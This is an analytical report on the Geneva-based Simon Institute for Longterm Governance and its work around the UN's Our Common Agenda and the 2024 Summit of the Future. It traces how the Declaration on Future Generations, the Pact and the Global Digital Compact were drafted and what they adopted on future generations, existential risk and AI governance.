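# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Our Common Agenda and the Summit of the Future

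## A new institute and a UN report on the future, 2021 to early 2022

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works on how the United Nations and its member governments handle long-term risks and interests. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021. From 2022 it concentrated on the follow-up to *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on reforming international cooperation, and on the Summit of the Future, which Guterres proposed in that report. World leaders met for the Summit in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024 and adopted a Pact for the Future, with a Declaration on Future Generations as one of its annexes. It is hard to establish whether the institute caused any of the resemblance between those texts and what it wanted, partly because these ideas were reaching the UN by several routes at once in 2021.

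In this report, "future generations" means people who do not yet exist, not young people alive today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. UN drafters do not always distinguish between these terms.

### The institute and its method

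Seifert and Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations. A year later they founded EA Geneva, a local group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. The institute grew out of a working group within that group. Its founders believe in longtermism, roughly the view that the welfare of people in the far future deserves far more weight than politics gives it. They put that view in the institute's name but left out effective altruism because they feared reputational damage and politicisation. "Simon" refers to Herbert Simon, the political scientist and Nobel laureate who studied how people make decisions with limited mental capacity.

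Stauffer and Seifert (2021) announced the institute in March 2021 in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*. They argued that civilisation can flourish in the long run only if it survives global catastrophic risks, and they saw policymaking as the most influential tool for that. They thought policymaking would need reformed institutions, better decision-making, new narratives that include future generations, and agendas that cover unlikely but extreme events. The institute chose to start with decision-making, expecting that officials who reasoned better about uncertainty would be able to achieve the rest. So at its founding it had no campaign for a declaration or an envoy, though the founders already wanted the UN's development agenda after 2030 to cover catastrophic risks other than climate change.

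They planned to bring researchers and diplomats together and teach each side how the other works, leaving policy recommendations to specialists. This was partly out of caution, as they argued that public attention can backfire on an organisation too small to manage it. A year later they gave a second reason, which was that people in their field agreed there were few robust policy ideas to recommend, especially at the international level.

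Geneva suited this way of working. Almost every government keeps a diplomatic mission there, and Stauffer and Seifert expected what happened in the city to influence governments back home. Existing longtermist policy groups worked mostly on the United States and Britain, and almost no one worked on multilateral policy. But the UN General Assembly sits in New York, which became more of a drawback once the institute took up *Our Common Agenda*.

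*Update on the Simon Institute*, a review from the spring of 2022, puts the funding that the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance received in its first year at about CHF 144,000. Seifert was the only person working full-time. Stauffer worked there at most 60 per cent of the week while the University of Geneva paid his salary, and one contractor had just started. The founders had sent six proposals worth about $600,000 to EA Funds, which makes grants within effective altruism, and got $46,000. The funders worried that the institute had little track record in policy work that could do harm if done badly, so they paid for a minimal version as a trial. In exchange, the institute agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. The Swiss government's international law division signed an agreement for CHF 50,000 for a project on governing existential risk, and a collaboration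 with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface brought CHF 30,000 for an exercise on pandemic preparedness. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. These sums add up to more than the total received, presumably because some of the money had yet to arrive.

With that, the institute ran or helped run 18 events. One was a two-day online workshop it designed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, for about 30 people, half of them researchers and half officials and others who work on risk in international organisations. In November 2021 it hosted a dinner alongside a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, so that biosecurity researchers from Oxford could talk privately with senior delegates. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000 including staff time, and a grantmaker in the field told the founders it would have been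 worth about $50,000. The founders called their impact estimates educated guesses at best.

One reader, replying beneath the review, doubted that the UN mattered, because the New START treaty on nuclear weapons had come about outside it and the Biological Weapons Convention ran on a tiny budget. The founders had put off their full case for working with the UN to a later post. The same reader could not tell what the institute added, since it had mostly worked in collaborations. This second complaint seems to me the more lasting one, because a successful broker's results appear in other people's work, and outsiders cannot easily see what the broker contributed.

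### What Guterres proposed

The opportunity that gave the institute a direction came from governments. In September 2020, in a declaration for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, they asked the Secretary-General for recommendations on meeting current and future challenges. Guterres consulted widely, building on a survey that had reached 1.5 million people, and released *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021. It ranges over vaccines, social protection, taxation, alternatives to GDP, outer space and a good deal else. The institute counted 69 proposals and thought 17 of them directly relevant to longtermist goals. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Way Forward on Proposals for Our Common Agenda* has 90 proposals and recommendations for the same document, so nobody should lean too hard on either figure. (IISD, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports on UN negotiations.)

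Guterres began his discussion of future generations by noting that demographers expect 10.9 billion people to be born by the end of the century, mostly in Africa and Asia. These people have no voice in decisions that will shape their lives, and earlier documents recognising duties to them had changed little in practice. He made four proposals in response.

A Declaration on Future Generations would spell out duties that a 1997 declaration by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had left general. It would also set up a way to share good practice and monitor how governments deal with long-term challenges. A Special Envoy for Future Generations would represent the interests of people born over the coming century, inside the UN and before governments. A Futures Laboratory would assess the future effects of major policies, report on large trends and catastrophic risks, and help governments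 learn forecasting methods. Finally, Guterres invited governments to reopen the Trusteeship Council as a forum acting on behalf of future generations, an idea the envoy would explore first. The council, one of the UN's principal organs, had supervised territories on their way to self-government and had been idle since the last of them became independent in 1994.

In a section of Our Common Agenda on extreme risks, Guterres wrote that some risks are now existential, and that governments should try to define them better but act without waiting for agreed definitions. He proposed giving governments a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years. He also proposed an Emergency Platform to bring together governments, UN bodies, international lenders, companies and experts in any large enough crisis, whatever its cause. The platform would have no permanent staff or headquarters. Agreed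 criteria would start it automatically and also end it. The automatic trigger is the plan's boldest feature, because governments would not decide during a crisis whether to convene the platform.

A Summit of the Future was to combine these proposals in September 2023, but it took place a year later. Guterres outlined seven tracks for it, including one on major risks and the Emergency Platform and one on succeeding generations, "for possible agreement" on the Declaration. Another would cover a Global Digital Compact, which could include the regulation of artificial intelligence.

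*Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021), written for effective altruist readers, noted that the passages on future generations in Our Common Agenda mostly cover the period up to about 2100. Longtermists usually consider many more centuries, and the institute soon planned to advise the UN on people living after 2100.

### The earlier attempt

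The ideas for representing future generations all predated 2021. Before Rio+20, the UN's conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, campaigners had hoped for a High Level Representative for Future Generations. Governments did not create one, and *After Rio+20* (Mason and Scheeberger, 2012) described widespread disappointment. Governments did agree to a paragraph inviting the Secretary-General, then Ban Ki-moon, to write a report on the subject.

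The resulting UN report, *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013), is more philosophical than most. Ban took up the objection that people who do not exist cannot hold rights, and a harder one from the philosopher Derek Parfit: since any policy changes which people will be born, it makes no particular future person better off. In reply to the first, he reported the view that duties do not strictly need a matching holder of rights. He also set out the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss's principle that each generation should pass on the planet in at least as good a condition as it received it, conserving the diversity of resources, the quality of the environment and fair access to both. Because nobody can know what future people will want, he favoured avoiding irreversible harm over promoting any particular picture of the good life. He also held that the poorest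 people alive today should not have to make sacrifices for humanity's long-term good.

Ban then listed possible institutions, including a special envoy and a High Commissioner for Future Generations (IISD 2013). Governments did little with these proposals, and eight years later Steven and Francuz (2021) wrote that the recommendations had yet to be taken forward. Their paper, *Future Thinking and Future Generations*, was commissioned for *Our Common Agenda* and published by the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN. Their explanation for the lack of progress is partly political. Advocacy for future generations had come from a few Western European countries, while they estimated that 85 per cent of the people still to be born this century will live in Africa or Asia. National guardians for the future had generally lasted only as long as they did not wield too much power. Steven and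 Francuz also thought the debate had wrongly started with offices and structures, before anyone had settled what problem these should solve.

Guterres acknowledged that the envoy built on the 2013 proposal. This matters for any later claim of credit, because the idea had been in UN documents for eight years before the Simon Institute existed.

### How existential risk reached the report

The language of existential risk has a more recent source. According to the Simon Institute's review, Toby Ord and staff of CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, helped introduce two concepts to *Our Common Agenda* through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. The concepts were existential risk and "intergenerational global public goods", which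 benefit people across borders and generations. The Simon Institute was an interested party. It worked with the people it credits, shared their aims, and asked for about CHF 4 million in the same document, partly on the grounds that they had created an opportunity for its work.

Other sources also support Ord's involvement. finm and ab report that the UN asked Ord to contribute as an outside expert, and that he argued that "future generations" does not just mean young people and that institutions should prepare for risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Both points are in the published text. Steven and Francuz thank Ord for advice on their paper, which they discussed with Guterres's staff while the report was being prepared. The United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists *The Precipice* among its sources.

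There is less evidence that CSER and FLI influenced the report. Neither appears among the written contributions in that list, but the list is explicitly incomplete and would hardly show personal contacts, so little can be inferred from their absence. I would treat Ord's influence as well supported and theirs as plausible hearsay. Whoever introduced the concept did not control its use, since the report elsewhere also calls large-scale disinformation an "existential risk to humanity", a usage finm and ab found dispiriting.

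The institute said that the Secretary-General's office had approached it after the report, because of its workshops and publications, and asked it to contribute to the follow-up. It did not claim to have shaped the report. By spring 2022 it called the follow-up its biggest opportunity, and its detailed plan came in July.

### How governments turn a proposal into a UN text

*Our Common Agenda* was Guterres's own report. It did not bind any government, and finm and ab warned that ambitious talk in diplomacy usually fails to produce concrete change. Thomas Hale, an Oxford scholar of global policy who had played a small part in the consultations, made the same point more mildly in *‘Our Common Agenda’*. He thought a declaration might embolden courts to resist short-sighted policies, but only if member states took up the proposals.

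Taking them up means negotiating a text, and the procedure is specialised enough that UNITAR, the UN's training institute, has produced a handbook with flowcharts for new delegates. For a summit declaration, the General Assembly first mandates the summit and decides what kind of document it should produce. The Assembly's President then appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, by custom one from a richer and one from a poorer country, to draft the text and lead the talks. They hear governments' views, and often those of outside organisations, before issuing a zero draft, the first full version. Delegations, many speaking through blocs, go through it paragraph by paragraph, and the co-facilitators issue successive revisions.

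When they think agreement is close, they place the text under silence. Delegations get a deadline, commonly two or three days, and if none objects in writing, the text stands. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens negotiations. The Assembly then adopts the document, if possible by consensus, which means that no government objects strongly enough to demand a vote. A government can join a consensus and still read out a statement distancing itself from a paragraph it dislikes.

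An outside group has its best chance of influencing the text before the zero draft, while the co-facilitators are still collecting ideas. After that, it needs a delegation willing to propose its wording. The drafts seldom show where a phrase came from.

The wording of the Assembly's first response to Guterres changed as governments worked towards consensus. Eight countries, including Denmark, Mexico, Rwanda and Singapore, proposed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to "initiate follow-up action". Under the version that passed on 15 November 2021, he was instead to inform governments and consult them about follow-up, according to IISD. The number of sponsoring governments grew from eight to 166, but Belarus asked for an "unhurried" process, and Pakistan wanted governments to be able to decide on each proposal separately.

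Such a resolution does not legally bind states. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations to governments, but its power to make decisions is mainly limited to the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and subsidiary bodies. Diplomats therefore argue over a resolution's verbs. The Assembly uses "decides" when it does something itself, such as convening a summit or creating a post, and "requests" usually when it gives the Secretary-General a task. "Calls upon" and "invites" both urge governments to act, but "invites" is weaker. In the November resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled “Our Common Agenda”* (2021), governments "welcomed" the submission of the report as a basis for further consideration, which was friendly but did not endorse any of its proposals.

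"Takes note of" is weaker still. The phrase is neutral and expresses neither approval nor disapproval, according to the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001), a decision adopted because delegates had so often argued over it. Governments would use the phrase in 2024 in the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, taking note of Guterres's proposal to appoint the Special Envoy without approving it.

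## What the institute planned and submitted, 2022 to early 2024

By the summer of 2022 the institute had got to know the UN staff responsible for several of Guterres's proposals, and it rewrote its strategy around what they were asking for. The result, the Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022), is a ten-page working document from July of that year, with tasks running to the following summer. ("OCA" stands for *Our Common Agenda*.)

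The institute now judged 15 of the 69 proposals directly relevant to long-term governance, down from 17 a few months earlier, and gave no reason for the change. It prioritized seven proposals. Two were summits, the Summit of the Future and a World Social Summit due in 2025, and the institute knew too little about them to plan more than a probable retreat. For each of the other five, it set a goal, a level of effort and, in most cases, some outputs.

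| Proposal | What the institute wanted | Effort | Planned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism | Recommendations that take the long term into account, and a lasting relationship with the Board | High | Two draft papers, a briefing, a report on governing advanced AI |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | An accurate account of catastrophic and existential risks, including those from new technologies | High | Two papers, both through the UN's disaster risk office |
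| Global Digital Compact | Input on the safety of very powerful AI | Low to medium | One submission, one meeting with the UN's technology envoy |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Coverage of catastrophic and existential risks, and of people born after 2100 | Low to medium | Taking part in one consultation, a one-page note on practical tools such as foresight |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Mention of the same risks, and of unborn generations | Low | Not yet decided |

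The institute had two goals for the Declaration, both easy to check against the text that governments later adopted. It wanted to "Ensure declaration also covers GCRs/x-risks", meaning global catastrophic and existential risks, and it wanted the term "future generations" to "include unborn generations up to and beyond 2100", which went further than Guterres had.

Yet the institute planned to spend little time on the Declaration, and less on the envoy. It saw a better chance of direct impact with the Advisory Board and the risk report. Guterres had asked the Board for recommendations, which would help set the Summit's agenda, and the official leading the risk report already shared the institute's concern for future generations. The institute called the Declaration "symbolically important" and hoped it might lead to concrete institutions such as the envoy, but noted that it needed more capacity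 to work on either. These priorities were reasonable for such a small organisation, but they meant that it began as a minor participant in the two proposals that its joint submissions later focused on.

The institute described its approach as "pull" and "push". Pull meant starting from a UN proposal, working out what the officials behind it would need, and supplying that, usually as a report or briefing. Push meant taking an idea from existential risk researchers and finding a place for it in the UN process, through retreats, dinners with key people and further briefings. The institute planned for research groups such as CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI to contribute to or review most of the papers.

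The plan included little on how to win diplomatic support, a serious gap because only governments negotiate UN texts. In the column for this, the institute wrote "TBD" for all five proposals. Elsewhere it listed an alliance of governments, mainly from the Global South, as something to build, and noted that no country had yet come forward to champion *Our Common Agenda*.

### Whether UN texts are worth the effort

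The institute's main argument for the work was that UN texts create "path dependencies". If *Our Common Agenda* succeeded, it would lead to new processes, bodies and policies, such as the risk report, the Futures Laboratory and the Global Digital Compact, that would support future generations for decades. If it failed, the ideas of existential risk and future generations might be diluted, politicised or stigmatised. The institute's model was the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which governments adopted in 2015 and which it credited with spreading sustainability policy to every sector worldwide. It also thought that drafting the SDGs helped explain why governments had paid so little attention to Ban's 2013 report.

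Nuño, the reader who doubted that the UN mattered, had already questioned this model in a reply to the Simon Institute's spring review on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. Nuño described trying to find out how governments had chosen the SDGs and how much the goals had changed American aid spending, without really being able to tell in either case. The institute was asking for about $4 million, so Nuño wanted at least a rough estimate of how much that money would improve *Our Common Agenda* and how much funding the agenda would then influence.

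Nuño also asked whether CSER would have run its workshops without the institute, and what share of their value came from the institute. Even so, Nuño thought a grant made sense because it could bring a large benefit, though it was unlikely to succeed. Nuño later reread the comment and did not think it was exactly wrong, but regretted setting an "inhuman" bar for people trying to run an organisation.

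The institute replied briefly, thanking Nuño for "very reasonable critiques" and saying it had intended to respond in depth but kept finding better uses of its time. By then it had secured around two years of funding. It recommended its blog, but admitted that it wrote the blog for UN readers and that Nuño might "understandably remain on the fence".

The founders, Stauffer, Seifert and Ammann, gave a fuller defence in *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, undated slides for a workshop with longtermist researchers. They considered the objection that the UN is weak, and put its total budget at about 50 billion, compared with some 80 billion for Switzerland's. They answered that nothing can replace the UN, because it offers instruments such as treaties that no single government has, and that global norms take several attempts to establish. Their examples included the Kellogg–Briand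 Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. They also considered the objection that a few powerful countries decide most of what matters, including how AI develops. They replied that national and international work are compatible and that a catastrophe can begin in a small country.

They had less to say against the complaint that nobody can trace cause and effect in international policymaking. They wrote that a lack of evidence is no reason to stay out, and that there was still "a lot to learn" about whether the work was worth it. This is candid, but it doesn't answer Nuño's question about the institute's own contribution. Even if UN texts shape policy for decades, a funder still needs to know how much of a given text would have been there without the institute.

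### The Advisory Board and the papers on risk

The institute's work for the Advisory Board was meant to be its most direct route to the Summit, but it is the hardest to trace. Stauffer contributed as a research fellow at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, which supported the Board. In July 2022 the institute called this a formal collaboration, although it still listed a contract with the centre as something to deliver. The same list includes the two papers, the briefing and the report on AI only as plans, so it is not evidence of what the Board received.

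*A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), the report of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, called generations yet to be born the "most excluded group in the multilateral system". The Board wanted the Summit's declaration to recognise the rights of future generations, and it strongly supported an envoy with a broad mandate to hold the multilateral system to its commitments. It also asked for a timeline for developing a global system of AI governance based on common standards. These recommendations suited the institute, but it was not their only possible source. Guterres had proposed the envoy before the Board existed, and the Board met hundreds of people in a year of consultations. The phrase "future-fit", which the Board applied to the multilateral system, resembles the institute's plan to "future-proof" the report, but a committee of senior UN officials was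 using the same language for principles of its own.

The institute was not among the twelve donors and supporters the Board thanked by name. This omission shows little, because the list covers money and in-kind help, and the Board thanked its other contributors without naming them. The Stauffer fellowship is good evidence that the institute had access, but it does not link any particular recommendation to the institute.

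The July plan included a paper on catastrophic and existential risks with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations. Those two organisations, CSER and the institute published it on 14 September 2023 as *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). Stauffer was the first of its seven authors and Seifert the last, and the other five came from UNDRR, the Council, CSER and University College London. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* argues that human choices about infrastructure, politics, military capacity and technology drive the largest risks. An online session of UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* covered the same subject, and the organisers introduced it with Guterres's call in *Our Common Agenda* for better definitions of such risks.

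The institute had planned a second paper, on existential risk and rapid technological change, for a review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* is very probably that paper, although the matching title does not prove who wrote it. The study concentrates on biotechnology and AI, and argues that existential risk already falls within the Sendai Framework, so governments would not need a new mandate to deal with it. Both papers were background for officials. The Secretary-General's office was to write the risk report, and in July 2022 the institute was still waiting to hear what that office wanted from it.

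### Submissions on AI

The institute prepared its submission to the Global Digital Compact after January 2023. It had already held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" and reviewed other organisations' submissions so that its own would add something. Its paper *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* deals with the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The institute explained that developers make these systems more capable by adding computing power but cannot predict which capabilities will appear, and that even the engineers do not know how a system reaches its conclusions. Nobody can yet reliably make such systems follow human values, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem.

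The institute traced bias, surveillance, misinformation and a possible loss of human control over critical infrastructure to the same two shortcomings: developers do not answer for the harm their systems cause, and they lack tools to examine how those systems work internally. Its central argument was that campaigners on these seemingly separate problems could therefore form a coalition behind the same remedies, even if they disagreed about which danger was worst.

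It proposed four measures. The UN should build up its own expertise, partly by paying for specialists from poorer countries to spend time in AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and partly by having the proposed Futures Laboratory hire forecasters. Governments should coordinate independent audits of advanced systems through a forum like one that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for nuclear regulators. Companies and states should report incidents in a common format, with protection for whistleblowers. Standards bodies should agree on safety standards that are compatible across countries but not necessarily identical.

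The submission does not contain the words "existential risk". This was probably deliberate, because the institute had written in its spring review that talk of existential risk often puts off policymakers who want to concentrate on progress. The omission was also awkward, since the institute's July plan aimed to protect the idea of existential risk from dilution.

When the co-facilitators released the Compact's zero draft in the spring of 2024, the institute wrote a seven-page response. Schmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, summarised its main points for the EA Forum. The institute wanted the drafters to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI, so that controls on advanced AI would not delay access to narrow AI, and to agree on red lines beyond which a risk would be unacceptable. It asked them to acknowledge what countries of the Global South contribute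 to the AI supply chain. It also objected that the draft left out where and how governments would make decisions about AI. Schmidt noted that the Compact had received hundreds of contributions, including from China, Microsoft and private individuals. With so many contributions, it would be hard to attribute a phrase in the final text to any one contributor.

### Joint texts on future generations

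The institute's work on the Declaration and the envoy became more visible in the second half of 2023. In March 2023, the Secretary-General's office had opened a series of policy briefs for the Summit with the UN's *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023). Malou Estier replied for the institute on 16 August with *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (2023), which linked sustainable development with the welfare of future generations and the prevention of global shocks and existential catastrophes. Estier recommended appointing the envoy, raising ambitions for the Futures Laboratory and adopting the Declaration. All three were Guterres's ideas from 2021, so the institute was supporting existing proposals rather than adding its own.

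A month later Estier was one of fifteen contributors to a memo for the ministers who would meet on 21 September to prepare for the Summit. The others came from Oxford, the UN Foundation, the Legal Priorities Project, the International Chamber of Commerce and several other organisations. They included Thomas Hale and David Steven, who had both been writing about future generations at the UN since 2021. The memo, *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues, 2023), asked ministers to signal support for the Declaration, tie it to the UN's 2030 development agenda and give negotiators guidance on two matters.

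They wanted the definition of future generations to exclude young people alive today, because young people deserve representation in their own right, not as stand-ins for others, and because concern for people not yet born extends well beyond youth groups, for instance to associations of the elderly and indigenous groups. To implement the commitments, they wanted a "voice" for future generations in the UN system, such as a special envoy or a high commissioner, and a forum where governments could exchange experience.

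Hale and colleagues also argued that the young countries of the Global South, where most future people will be born, had the most to gain because they have little weight in international institutions. The contributors thought governments were closer to agreement on future generations than on some other parts of the Summit, and that the theme could help build consensus on the rest. They wanted the Declaration settled before the Summit so that governments could use the meeting to start carrying it out.

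Estier then endorsed a joint submission for the zero draft of the Pact. Seven of the submission's nine endorsers had contributed to the September memo, and two belonged to Future of Climate Cooperation, the initiative that served as the point of contact. The submission contained eight requests, each with suggested wording and proposed actions. Four were for the Pact's opening section and four for its chapter on youth and future generations.

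For the opening, they wanted the Pact to define future generations as distinct from youth. They based their definition on the Maastricht Principles, a recent statement of the human rights of future generations, and added that today's decisions can affect people born "years, decades, or many centuries in the future". They also proposed a task force from civil society, business and universities to identify issues that affect future generations across different fields. Finally, they asked governments to build the Pact's principles into the 2030 Agenda and to modernise governance so that it could adapt quickly to unforeseen shocks, including risks from emerging technologies.

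The requests for the chapter went further. The endorsers wanted governments to apply the principle of fairness between generations at every level of governance, and described it as well established in law and present in nearly half of national constitutions. (The memo had put the share at around 40 per cent.) They wanted well-funded foresight work inside the UN and a report on future generations every five years. They also called for national offices for future generations, and cited as good practice an ombudsperson, reserved seats in parliament, a publicly funded council of experts and making it easier to sue on behalf of people not yet born. They asked for the Special Envoy, a Forum for Future Generations and periodic reviews of how well governments were keeping to the principle. The reviews were probably the hardest request for governments to accept, because their own conduct would have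 been examined.

The joint submission does well on one goal of the July 2022 plan and badly on the other. The phrase "many centuries" clearly includes people born after 2100. But the endorsers did not mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and neither had the contributors to the September memo. They came closest with "unforeseen global shocks" and risks from technology. A broad coalition may have settled on what all its members could sign. The institute was also not alone in making these demands. In January 2023, months before Estier's response, Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023) had argued from Oxford, in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, for a clear definition, attention to existential risk, an envoy and a forum. The submission had nine endorsers and another organisation was the contact, so nobody outside the group can tell which sentences, if any, Estier wrote.

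Putting its name to a list like this was a departure for the institute, which in the spring of 2022 was still willing to offer policy ideas only jointly with specialists. The memo and the joint submission arguably keep to that rule, since scholars of law and public policy signed both. The submission on AI is harder to reconcile with it, because the institute consulted others but issued four recommendations under its own name alone. The institute may have felt safer making recommendations once Guterres and the Advisory Board had made specific proposals. It had set out to help officials reason better about uncertainty, and was now asking governments to create a particular post and forum.

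## What governments negotiated and adopted in 2024

Governments negotiated the Declaration on Future Generations separately from the Pact but planned to annex it to the Pact. The Netherlands had led the talks since June 2022, first with Fiji and then with Jamaica, according to the United Nations web page *Declaration on Future Generations*. By 2024 the co-facilitators were ambassadors Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Brian Wallace of Jamaica. They consulted outside groups online in mid-January and took written suggestions until 22 January. But when they presented the zero draft on 26 March, they said it was based on what governments had sent them in February, IISD (2024) reported.

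The School of International Futures (2024), which had contributed to the September 2023 memo alongside the institute, then advised its network to lobby national governments. Governments had until 19 April to comment on the draft.

### How the wording changed

Brandt and Wallace issued four drafts of the United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations before the final negotiations: the Zero Draft in March, REV1 at the end of May, REV2 on 2 July and REV3 on 13 August.

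In March, the definition of future generations covered generations that do not exist and that "are yet to come and who will eventually inherit this planet". In May, the co-facilitators shortened it to "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", and that wording did not change again. The definition excludes young people alive today. It has no end date, so it includes people born after 2100 without mentioning them.

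Governments found it harder to agree that future generations have rights. The zero draft would have guaranteed "the rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity". The word "rights" became "ability" in May and "opportunity" in July. A right to health stayed in the text a little longer, but by August the text gave future generations no rights of their own. The Advisory Board had asked for such rights, and the drafts do not explain why governments dropped them.

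None of the four drafts contains the words "existential" or "catastrophic". The March draft had governments recognise "complex and interrelated challenges and risks" that would compound harm to future generations if nobody dealt with them. The May draft kept the risks but dropped the harm to future generations, and in July the co-facilitators put "opportunities" ahead of the challenges and risks. The passage closest to the institute's subject was a promise to prepare for "future global shocks", which was in the text from the first draft.

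On emerging technology, the drafters shifted the emphasis from safe systems to responsible use. One principle in the zero draft called for "safe, secure and trustworthy technology and innovation", but by August it called for "the responsible and ethical use of science, technology and innovation". The drafters also cut the words "in a constructive and safe manner" from a pledge to reduce technological risks. The institute saw these changes as a loss, because using an unpredictable AI system responsibly does not make it safe.

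In the March and May drafts, governments "encouraged" Guterres to appoint an envoy, and in the July draft they "requested" it, which is stronger. Six weeks later they only took note of the proposal. The envoy had always been one of four options joined by "and/or", so governments could drop it without rewriting the rest of the text. The drafts do not identify the governments that opposed the post.

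The other three options concerned follow-up. In the zero draft these were an annual forum or high-level meeting that would review the Declaration every five years, a place on the General Assembly's agenda, and an annual report. By July the forum was gone, leaving a review meeting every five years. By August governments had also dropped the agenda item and were offering one meeting and one report, both during the Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028.

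### Which governments objected

Brandt and Wallace (2024) placed the August draft under a three-day silence procedure. Several delegations broke silence, and IISD reported 20 disputed paragraphs. In *Broken Silence*, Surasky (2024) listed the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, as having done so. The list warrants some caution because Surasky also named the United Kingdom, instead of the Netherlands, as a co-facilitator. It also does not show which countries disputed which paragraphs.

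Delegations objected to 11 of the 13 commitments. Surasky attributed most of the objections to old disputes over nuclear disarmament, migration, the meaning of "family", remedies for colonial wrongs and the return of cultural property. Another was over the principle that all countries share responsibility for the environment but rich ones should do more, which the G77 and China wanted and others resisted. The disputed passages did not include the definition or the paragraph on the envoy, and by August the envoy's opponents seem to have already got what they wanted.

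The co-facilitators sent a revised text to the Assembly's President on 9 September. In their covering letter, quoted in Surasky's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), they reported that one unnamed delegation still had concerns about the passages on families and nuclear weapons, and another about those on past injustices and migration. All four passages changed again before the Summit, so both delegations may have won something in exchange for joining the consensus. For instance, the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons was dropped from the Declaration but stayed in the Pact. Surasky had thought consensus was a long way off and expected governments to settle for a weak text.

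### The Pact and the Global Digital Compact

The adopted documents appear together in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). The Pact's 56 actions are grouped into five chapters, on sustainable development, peace and security, science and technology, youth and future generations, and global governance. In its opening, world leaders wrote that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", a phrase that the Declaration lacks. In the chapter on peace, they also called nuclear war a possible existential threat to humanity.

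In the chapter on youth and future generations, governments recognised that "children and youth are distinct groups from future generations", as campaigners had insisted. The result was odd for those campaigners, because all four of the chapter's actions are about young people, and for future generations it refers to the Declaration.

Governments asked Guterres to strengthen the UN's capacity for "futures thinking and foresight" (Action 33) and decided to improve the organisation's strategic foresight (Action 45). They did not use either action to create the Futures Laboratory or to request the Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, which was one of the institute's priorities.

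Governments dropped the Emergency Platform and its automatic trigger. In Action 54, they asked Guterres only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN response to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. The action defines these shocks as events that severely disrupt a large share of countries and people and affect several sectors at once. An armed conflict does not by itself count as one.

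The Global Digital Compact has more substance on AI. Governments committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN to assess risks, opportunities and effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also within the UN, to bring governments and others together alongside existing UN meetings. The Assembly was to negotiate over the following year how both would work. Governments also promised to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems, called on standards bodies to agree on compatible standards that uphold safety, and asked Guterres for voluntary funding options for AI training and equipment in developing countries. They will review the whole Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

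These outcomes only partly match the institute's four proposals on AI. The panel should add to the UN's expertise, and the appeal to standards bodies is close to what the institute asked for. But the Compact's objective on AI does not include independent audits or a common system for reporting incidents. It also omits the red lines and the distinction between narrow and advanced AI that the institute had requested in its response to the zero draft. The Dialogue lets governments discuss AI, but the Compact gives it no power to make decisions.

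The Compact does not cover military AI. In Action 27 of the Pact, governments agreed to keep assessing the risks of military AI and to continue talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The talks aim to develop an instrument, but governments left its legal form open.

### The vote on 22 September

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future* (2024) records that the Assembly's President released the final drafts only on the eve of the Summit. When the meeting opened, Russia proposed an amendment. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that its backers included Iran, North Korea and Syria. The amendment opposed intervention in matters of national sovereignty and gave primacy to talks between governments, which would have reduced the role of civil society and business.

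Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, so governments never voted on the amendment. They then adopted the Pact and both annexes without a vote. The vote on the motion shows that very few governments were willing to reopen the Pact that day, but it is not a count of support for the Pact.

### What became of the requests

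The table compares the adopted texts with the requests in the institute's July 2022 plan and in the joint submission. Paragraph numbers refer to the Declaration unless the entry names another document.

| Request | Made in | Adopted wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define future generations as people not yet born | Plan and submission | Generations that "do not yet exist" (preamble) | Adopted |
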